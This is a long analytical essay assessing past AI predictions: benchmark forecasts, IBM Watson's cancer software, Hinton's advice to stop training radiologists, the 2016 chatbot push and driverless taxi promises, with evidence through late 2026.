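Todd blames some of his own misses on treating exponential growth as linear. When scores grow exponentially, the same progress that takes them from 2 to 4 per cent would take them from 10 to 20, though many people would expect it to take them only to 12. For example, the forecasters in the first MATH forecast expected the score to slightly less than double from 6.9 per cent in a year, but it doubled almost three times.

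A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100 per cent, so at that point it makes more sense to look at how fast the errors shrink. The AI Digest forecasters may have overlooked this on SWE-benchVerified. After o3, the best system still failed on 28 per cent of the problems. Reaching 88 per cent required cutting those failures by more than half in a year, and developers cut them by about a third.

No extrapolation from earlier scores would have predicted Minerva's jump on MATH, because those scores had barely risen. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was increasing "very slowly" with model size. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier rate, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two, which was sensible given his uncertainty but proved too slow.

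Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. In the 2022 tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence was already predicting that a training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

Caution is usually a good habit in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Superforecasters earn the title by giving low odds to dramatic events, but AI was one of the few subjects where such events kept happening from 2022 to 2026.

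### Which questions get asked

The choice of forecasting questions could make the underestimation look more general than it was. Researchers design a benchmark around tasks that current systems fail, so its scores have little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Once a benchmark becomes well known, companies work to improve their results on it, and forecasting questions tend to be about well-known benchmarks. Few people write questions about abilities that no laboratory is trying to improve, and forecasters might well expect too much progress on those.

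There are hints of this in the older records. Planned Obsolescence notes that the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 underestimated progress in language and programming but overestimated it in games and robotics. Forecasters have also generally been right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, as Todd acknowledges. The underestimates are concentrated in language, programming and mathematics, where the companies put most of their effort.

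Timing also distorts the results. If someone predicts in 2024 that AI will prove a famous theorem in 2054, a proof in 2026 immediately shows that the forecast was too slow. If the forecast was too fast, nobody will know until 2054. A scorecard drawn up in 2026 will therefore find many long-range forecasts that were too slow and hardly any that were too fast, even if both errors are equally common. This affects the survey of researchers and Todd's entries for the end of 2026. It doesn't affect the AI Digest survey or the resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, because their deadlines had passed and errors in either direction were visible. In both, AI's test scores were still higher than most forecasts.

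A good record of forecasting test scores also doesn't carry over to larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI or any other threat would be by 2100. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent.

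## Watson Health and the replacement of radiologists

Critics who think AI is overpromised often cite two examples from medicine. After its Watson computer won a television quiz in 2011, IBM promised to turn it into an assistant for doctors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Both statements came with dates that have now passed, though nobody entered them in a forecasting tournament.

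### From a quiz show to a cancer hospital

Watson beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. The day after the contest's last episode aired, IBM announced that it would adapt Watson for medicine with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and that the first products would be available in 18 to 24 months.

To answer a clue, Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and scored each one in many ways, for instance by checking whether the dates fitted. It combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right, and pressed the buzzer only if the best estimate was high enough. IBM's engineers had worked out the weight of each score by running the program on thousands of old clues.

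Watson's ability to answer Jeopardy! clues was real, and IBM demonstrated it against strong opponents. But it relied on each clue having one right answer that somebody had already written down. Cancer treatment has no such record of right answers. Doctors learn, often years later, how a patient did on the treatment she received, but they never learn how she would have done on another.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) describes software that would analyse the records of patients with leukaemia or lung cancer, help doctors choose each patient's care and match patients with clinical trials. The partners announced the project in October 2013 as part of the hospital's campaign to end cancer.

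The University of Texas System, which includes the hospital, published an audit of the project in January 2017. The project had cost more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The auditors found that the hospital had skirted the university system's purchasing rules, as reported in The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). OPEN MINDS's *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* adds that the hospital never put the IBM system into use. It couldn't work with current patients' data because nobody had adapted it to the hospital's new patient records.

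The auditors gave no opinion on whether the software worked. They found that a very expensive product never reached patients, but bad management could have caused that even if the software was good. The evidence about the quality of Watson's advice comes from a different product.

### How Watson for Oncology chose treatments

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor supplied the details of a case, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports that IBM said the program covered 13 cancers, was used by 230 hospitals and based its recommendations on data from real patients.

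The claim about real patients was misleading. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on slides that a senior Watson Health doctor had presented inside IBM a year earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* summarises the slides' explanation that IBM's engineers and the New York hospital had trained the program on a few hypothetical cases, using the treatments that a few specialists preferred. A hospital in another country that bought Watson for Oncology was therefore getting something close to the opinions of a small group of doctors in Manhattan. In this respect the program resembled the expert systems of the 1980s.

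KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that the slides also mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified while the company was promoting the product. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one of them, in which the program recommended giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

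Morris (2018) points out in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients came to harm. According to HealthExec, IBM replied that STAT had described an out-of-date version of the product. A handful of examples is also too few to estimate how often the advice was bad. But IBM's staff had no reason to make the product look worse than it was, so the slides are strong evidence that the company knew of serious faults while it was selling the program.

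The Daily Beast's *IBM supercomputer suggested unsafe and incorrect cancer treatments* quotes a doctor at a Florida hospital who told IBM why the hospital had bought Watson: "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision." A hospital could attract patients by advertising that it had Watson, whether or not its doctors followed Watson's advice.

### Why agreement with doctors proves little

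IBM did have favourable studies. Cancer Health's *IBM's supercomputer allegedly made often inaccurate cancer treatment recommendations* reports that cancer researchers were impressed by results presented at a large oncology conference in 2017. Most such studies measured concordance, or how often Watson's advice matched what doctors had chosen.

In the best-known study, published in 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations for 638 breast cancers with those of a specialist board at a cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. They reported agreement in 93 per cent of cases, generously counting any case in which Watson had listed the board's choice as either recommended or worth considering. When doctors at a South Korean hospital compared Watson's first choices for colon cancer with their own, the two matched only about half the time.

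Even perfect agreement between Watson and the board wouldn't show that patients benefited. In Bengaluru, they agreed on about 593 patients, who would have received an acceptable treatment either way. Watson could have benefited only the other 45 or so patients at that hospital, and the study didn't establish whether its recommendations for them were better than the board's. Settling such disagreements requires comparing how long patients live under each recommendation, preferably in a randomised trial.

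Concordance matters more for a hospital with no cancer specialists, where a program that reliably copied a good specialist would help. But copying only helps if local patients can get and afford the same drugs. A program that matches one board's recommendations 93 per cent of the time may still be dangerous in the remaining cases, and doctors without specialist training are the least likely to notice a dangerous recommendation.

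By 2015 Watson Health was a separate division, and IBM spent about $4 billion on companies that held health data. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the undisclosed price at more than $1 billion. Most of what IBM sold came from the companies it had bought, so the price is weak evidence of the cancer software's value.

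### How much of Watson was deep learning

Very little of the Watson that won on television was deep learning. IBM called the system DeepQA, but "deep" referred to its analysis of language, and the match took place more than a year before the ImageNet result that made deep learning popular. IBM published too little about Watson for Oncology to show exactly which methods it used. It was reportedly trained on a few invented cases, which would have been far too few for deep learning, which had needed over a million photographs for ImageNet. IBM later also used the Watson name for speech and image software, some of which relied on deep learning.

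Watson's failure is therefore weak evidence about the methods behind the AI of 2026, but much stronger evidence about promises. IBM showed a capability in one field and sold a product in another, with a claim about its data that its own staff knew to be wrong. That was hype by any reasonable definition, even before anyone knew how the business would end. The product claim failed because the software didn't give doctors reliable advice. IBM's larger hopes for cancer care depended on a working product, so they were never properly tested.

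### What Hinton said

The radiologist story does concern deep learning. Hinton made his remark at a 2016 conference in Toronto, and *Is the singularity near*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist, has the fullest transcription. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. He reasoned that a machine could learn from far more cases than a doctor ever sees. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already," a qualification that most retellings omit.

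The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling. He separates it into a prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, and a prescription, that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the prediction, but he had no special knowledge of other things the prescription depended on, such as how hospitals work, how many scans doctors order and who is liable for mistakes.

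Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists also depended on his estimate of five years rather than ten. American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so someone who started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022. If machines had taken over by then, the training would have been wasted. If machines had needed ten years, the new radiologist would have done several years of useful work first, which hospitals would have lost by following his advice.

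### Did AI learn to read scans better than doctors?

AI models soon outperformed radiologists on narrow diagnostic tasks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 deep-learning model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all its clearances for medical AI.

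To get clearance, the maker of a tool that assists a doctor only has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. Most models look for a single finding in one type of image. A radiologist who wanted help with a normal day's work would have to switch between dozens of them, and none would detect a problem it wasn't designed to find. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of the scans.

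This is slowly changing. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that looks for several kinds of abnormality and is based on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software is reportedly one of the first of its kind (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*), but it still covers only one part of the body and one type of image.

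Good test results have misled radiologists before. In the 1990s, trials suggested that an earlier generation of software helped doctors find cancer on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay extra for it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002 found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a group without them caught 68 per cent. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have relaxed when the computer flagged nothing. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

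The most useful evidence comes from real screening programmes, and the best of it is from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026), published in The Lancet in January 2026, presents the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial AI system rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

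The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whose last mammogram looked normal. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). From this, the researchers concluded that screening with AI was no worse. The headline figure of 12 per cent fewer interval cancers is much less certain, because it corresponds to about 82 cases against 93, a difference that could easily be chance.

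The other results are more impressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less screen reading and that screening found 29 per cent more cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, a risk whenever screening finds more. But according to epocrates, specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the additional detections didn't come from more false alarms.

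MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can do about as well as two without it. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show that AI does better alone. The result is also less useful in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

Mammogram reading without a radiologist is starting in Europe. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that it had received the European certificate it needed for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others. A monitoring system checks each site's results and returns the site to full human reading if they drift outside set limits. Vara says it is the first company in the world to get such a certificate for breast screening. The announcement is Vara's account of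 its own product, and each country still has to decide whether to use the software.

Hinton's ten years ran out in the autumn of 2026. His prediction that machines would "do better than radiologists" came true almost at once if he meant spotting a named disease on a set of test images, but the products that regulators have cleared fall far short if he meant interpreting whatever scan arrives and noticing the unexpected. He was right that a machine would learn from more examples than any doctor. But he said it was obvious that this would be enough, when in 2016 he had mostly seen results on photographs and other test sets. His claim about capability was about half right, and he stated it far too confidently.

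### The shortage of radiologists

The advice to stop training radiologists was much worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. A recruitment platform counted 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital that uses more than 250 AI models, has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to The Decoder.

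Pay is the least clear of these signs. In the survey that Mousa cites, radiologists earned 48 per cent more than in 2015, but general inflation accounts for a good part of that. Long vacancies are better evidence of a shortage. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, stretches the evidence by discussing the prediction alongside a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists around San Francisco. Technologists take the images, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret them.

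These figures are all American, and other countries may differ. In the United States, stopping radiology training in 2016 would have been a serious mistake, because it would have meant about a thousand fewer new radiologists each year since the early 2020s, during a shortage.

### Why the job survived

The usual explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. In 2012 researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. The study is old and covers only hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans.

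Radiologists also have more scans to read. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25 per cent increase in their caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. Hospitals had a similar increase when they replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year, but the hospital laid nobody off. In the United States, use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order more scans when results arrive sooner.

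These two reasons alone don't explain why the profession grew. If AI had taken over all image reading, it would have freed 36 per cent of radiologists' time. If there had also been 25 per cent more cases, and all the remaining work had grown in proportion, hospitals would have needed 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8 times as many hours from radiologists as before, a fall of a fifth. The profession would have shrunk. The main reason it grew instead must be that AI has so far taken over only a small part of the reading.

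Mousa lists several obstacles that keep it from doing more. A model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital other than the one where it was trained, because the equipment, the patients and the way staff record results differ. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, the cases doctors most need help with. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

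The law and insurance also favour a human reader. The public programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, since one fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. To sell software for use without a doctor, a maker must also prove that the software will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, met this requirement, but only for good-quality pictures of adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage. Its maker agreed to compensate clinics for the program's errors.

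Some of these rules protect radiologists' incomes as well as patients. If a model were clearly safer than a doctor, a rule requiring the doctor's signature would be hard to defend. But the evidence from new hospitals suggests that models aren't yet clearly safer in most areas of radiology, so both the rules and the technical limits are currently holding AI back.

The tools that doctors do use haven't saved them much work yet either. In 2024 an estimated 48 per cent of radiologists used AI. In a survey the following year, only 19 per cent of respondents who had begun to try or use it reported a high degree of success. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reported in May that AI wasn't arriving fast enough to relieve radiologists' workload, because hospitals have to check and supervise each new tool. AI is used so little that it can hardly be the main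 cause of the rise in scans. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage are more likely causes.

### Early or wrong?

According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most images.

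Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called his prediction "way early" and gave two reasons. He hadn't considered that cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

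His memory of the prediction has shifted a little. In the interview he said he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, which is bolder than the claim in the transcription and omits the ten-year limit. He also recalled making the prediction in a hospital lecture rather than in public, although the famous version comes from a conference. He had apparently made it at a hospital too, because he told the conference that it "didn't go down too well" there.

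There is a fairly strong case that he was early about image reading. Screening programmes can already manage with much less human reading, and Vara's certificate allows software to report some mammograms alone, which is a move in the direction he described. A government that had treated his forecast as a reason to test AI in screening and prepare rules for it would have spent its money well.

Calling his advice "early" understates the error, because telling people to leave a profession too soon does harm. Dr Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worries that such talk may deter medical students and worsen the shortage. The effect claim behind the advice, that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists, was false within both of his deadlines, and it would have been doubtful even if machines had learned to read every scan by 2021.

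Other people made better forecasts than Hinton with the same information about the technology. Gans and his co-authors, who had looked into what radiologists do, discussed Hinton's remark in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles, which made their forecast cautious and easier to get right.

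Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their job was at obvious risk from AI and is thriving, so he concludes that people in other jobs should be reassured. This broader conclusion is harder to accept, because few occupations have a licence, a payment rule and an insurance market that all require a human signature.

Hinton's revised view would be easier to judge if it had a date, and he has come close to giving one. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports him saying that he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years moves the date to about 2031. If software is then reading most scans without a radiologist, he will have been ten years early about the task, though radiologists could still be in short supply.

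## The 2016 chatbot boom and driverless cars

Hinton's forecast was one of several from 2016 that did not come true on time but look more accurate now. That spring Facebook and Microsoft promised that people would deal with businesses by chatting to software, and over the next few years carmakers and technology firms promised driverless taxis. Hardly anybody had either by 2020. Both exist in 2026, though they differ from what the promoters described and often come from other companies.

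### What bots were going to replace

Satya Nadella introduced "conversations as a platform" at Microsoft's developer conference in March 2016. A few months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* described a world where "language will become the new user interface, bots are the new apps". Bots here are programs that people use by messaging them. In its invitation to developers, Microsoft said it expected people to turn away from screens, keyboards and mice. According to Desmond's *Betting on Bots* (2017), bots were meant to give access to services that companies had previously offered through apps or websites.

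Facebook opened its Messenger app, which had 900 million monthly users, to bots on 12 April (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Facebook Welcomes ‘Chat Bots’ to Its Messenger App*). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, said he had never met anyone who liked calling a business, and that "no one wants to install an app for each business" (SiliconANGLE, 2016). One of the first bots sold flowers for 1-800-Flowers, and Zuckerberg joked that customers would never have to call 1-800-Flowers again (International Business Times, *Facebook's Zuckerberg Releases Messenger Platform With Bot Store And Live Video API*).

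Neither company said when bots would overtake apps, but both invited businesses to build bots straight away, so their claim about the product applied to 2016.

### How the bots worked

Most of these bots relied on intent classification. A developer building a bot for a florist would list what customers might want to do, such as order flowers or track a delivery, and write a few dozen example sentences for each intent. A program trained on the examples assigned each message to one of these intents and picked out details such as a date or an address. The bot then followed a script. If the customer wanted to order and hadn't given an address, it asked for one.

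This works as long as customers want something on the list and say so plainly. Someone who writes "My sister hates lilies, what would you send her?" may get an offer of lilies, because the message looks like an order and contains the name of a flower. Errors also add up over a conversation. If a bot interprets 80 per cent of messages correctly and an order takes five messages, only about a third of orders go through without a mistake (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

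In 2015 Facebook had introduced a far more capable assistant called M, which could book tickets, haggle over a utility bill or draw a picture on request. According to Social Media Today, it could do this because contractors oversaw every request. It was only ever available to about 2,000 people in California. Facebook hoped that software would learn the work from the contractors. Until it did, M was good evidence that people would like such an assistant, but not that a computer could do the job.

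### The 70 per cent failure rate

In February 2017 the technology news site The Information reported that Facebook's bots could meet only about 30 per cent of requests without human help. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* and many others reported this as a 70 per cent failure rate. That figure is less precise than it sounds because it combines results from bots of very different quality, and Dice's *Bots* adds that it came from testing. A request that needed human help may also still have been answered. This distinction hardly matters to a business, though, because businesses wanted bots so that they could avoid paying people to handle requests.

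Netimperative quotes The Information's explanation that the "technology to understand human requests wasn't developed enough". Facebook responded by training bots for a narrower set of tasks. Syd Lawrence approved of the change, although he ran a company that built bots and so had a reason to praise them. "We're way away from AI being really useful," he told The Register. Its report, *Confirmed* (2017), found that the bots worked better once Facebook relied less on AI.

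Businesses were already leaving. Digiday's *Drop it like it’s bot* reports that the clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, dropped its bot and went back to email. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. In CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), the company says the project had taught it what people expected of an assistant.

Dropping the script didn't work at the time either. A week before Nadella's speech, Microsoft had released Tay, a bot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

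### What had changed by November 2022

ChatGPT is a language model and has no list of intents. It writes each reply from scratch, so developers don't have to foresee each question. Its input includes the earlier messages in the conversation, so a remark about lilies can still affect the answer three messages later.

This method wasn't available to Zuckerberg and Nadella in 2016. Google's researchers published the transformer fourteen months after the Messenger launch, and researchers spent several more years building larger models before one could hold a useful conversation. In 2020, critics found even GPT-3 fluent but empty. The older scripted bots usually asked users to rephrase a question they couldn't handle, while ChatGPT was liable to give a confident but false answer.

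People used ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the chatbot had 800 million weekly users. A year later, Google's head, Sundar Pichai, said that its Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Both figures are the companies' own counts and include people who ask one question and leave. Still, Gemini alone now has more users than Messenger had when Facebook opened it to bots.

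### Were the promoters of 2016 right after all?

Chatbot promoters in 2016 were right that people would ask software for things in ordinary language if it understood them, but mostly wrong about what this would replace. They expected every business to have its own bot and customers to stop installing apps. Instead, a handful of general assistants arrived, which are themselves apps. Nadella was still predicting the collapse of conventional business applications in December 2024.

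Facebook's claims for bots were hype, because they were stronger than its evidence and they attracted businesses to Messenger. Facebook knew that a contractor was involved in every request to its own best assistant. The best defence of the promoters is that you can foresee a use without knowing how anyone will achieve it. Someone who said in 1900 that people would one day cross the Atlantic in an afternoon didn't need to know about jet engines. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but Facebook was also offering a product, and Everlane hadn't signed up for something that another company would release in 2022. The later success of a different method doesn't change the fact that Facebook lacked the evidence in 2016.

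Nadella has a somewhat better claim to foresight than Zuckerberg, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. But that investment was separate from the 2016 bet on chatbots and was based on better evidence.

### Driverless cars by 2021

The promises about cars are easier to score because most of them came with a year.

| Promise | Due | Situation when it fell due |
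|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, for ride-hailing services | 2021 | No such car. Ford's partner Argo AI was starting to carry passengers in Miami, with safety drivers |
| Lyft, September 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them, and Lyft had sold its self-driving division |
| General Motors, November 2017: a driverless taxi service at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Postponed that July, with no new date |
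| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |

Ford and Volkswagen, the main backers of the self-driving company Argo, closed it in 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco that year. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

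Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. A forecaster who had predicted a driverless taxi somewhere in America by the end of 2020 would therefore have been right. But Waymo had planned a much larger service. In 2018 it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the next few years, enough by its estimate for a million trips a day.

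### The services of late 2026

Waymo is now the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch. The best independent check is the companies' filings with California's public utilities regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50 per cent more than a year earlier.

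The same filings show the service's weaknesses. Over the quarter, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Its remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, about four times for every hundred rides. Like M, Waymo uses people to help its software, but M needed them for every request.

Tesla is much further behind. It started carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and its head, Elon Musk, expected to remove these monitors from much of the city by the end of that year. Tesla announced in June 2026 that its unsupervised service covered the whole Austin area, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). City officials counted roughly 50 Tesla taxis there and more than 250 Waymos. Two months later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*,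 still treated the move to unsupervised driving as only probable. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include miles with a supervisor. Tesla does now run some cars without a steering wheel or pedals, the kind of vehicle Ford had promised for 2021.

Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October. Baidu (2026) reports that the service's cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, which can include driving with staff on board. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone.

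These businesses are real but still very small. Uber reported about 3.5 billion trips worldwide, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025. That is around 270 million a week, so Waymo's half a million is about 0.2 per cent of Uber's total. Lyft promised that driverless cars would provide most rides, but they did not in 2021 and still do not in 2026.

### Rare events and the cost of failure

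Driverless cars could already handle ordinary traffic in 2016, and a visitor who took a test ride would have seen little go wrong. The difficulty was that there are many kinds of unusual situation, each of them rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, such as a mattress in the road or a policeman waving cars through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles. It will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles. If engineers solve 900 of the 1,000, the car still fails once in 100,000 miles, and if they solve 990, it fails once in a million miles. A small test fleet may also drive for years before it meets a particular kind.

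Proving that a car is safe takes a long time for the same reason. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, their chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n = 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to drive that far.

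Kalra and Paddock published this in April 2016, four months before Ford made its promise. Ford could hope to shorten the process with simulations and a larger fleet, but it had no evidence that five years would be enough. Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles in September 2026. Even that falls short of the test, because the test assumes no deaths, and a man died in San Francisco in 2025 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is better. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes with injuries, though it is judging its own product.

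Regulators act on single incidents involving driverless cars because a car that misreads a road can kill someone, whereas a florist whose chatbot misunderstands an order need only apologise. In November 2026 three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other market too. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Similar incidents had happened in May, and Waymo had returned to the freeways only at the end of July, after a break of more than two months. Roadworks aren't especially rare, but every site looks different.

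Chatbots and driverless cars were therefore late for different reasons. More work on scripts would never have produced ChatGPT, which required a new method. The approach used for driverless cars already worked most of the time but needed years of improvement, which Waymo kept paying for after Ford and General Motors stopped.

### How late is too late?

Suppose we count the driverless taxi as having arrived in August 2026, ten years after Ford promised it within five years. One way to judge whether the promise was accurate but late is to find the latest arrival date at which someone who acted on it would still have done at least as well as someone who ignored it. That date varies from person to person, as some invented but plausible numbers show.

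An investor puts $100 million into a driverless taxi service in August 2016 and expects her stake to be worth $300 million once the service exists. Other risky investments, at 15 per cent a year, would triple her money in ln 3 / ln 1.15 ≈ 7.9 years, so the service would have to exist by the middle of 2024 to match them, and it arrived two years after that.

Suppose that in August 2016 a young man in London was deciding whether to train as a taxi driver, which means memorising thousands of streets. Training would take three years and cost him £6,000 a year in lost earnings, or £18,000 in all. The licence would then bring in an extra £9,000 a year, so he would recover his costs in August 2021, two years after qualifying. If driverless cars had replaced taxi drivers before then, he would have been right to believe the promise and not train. If he didn't train, each year they were late after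 that cost him £9,000, which came to £45,000 by August 2026. His loss was still growing that autumn, because Baidu was only testing its cars in London and Waymo was still preparing to open there.

A historian, who has nothing at stake, might ask whether driverless taxis arrived within a generation of the 2016 promise. If a generation is 25 years, the deadline is 2041, and the promise was met with fifteen years to spare.

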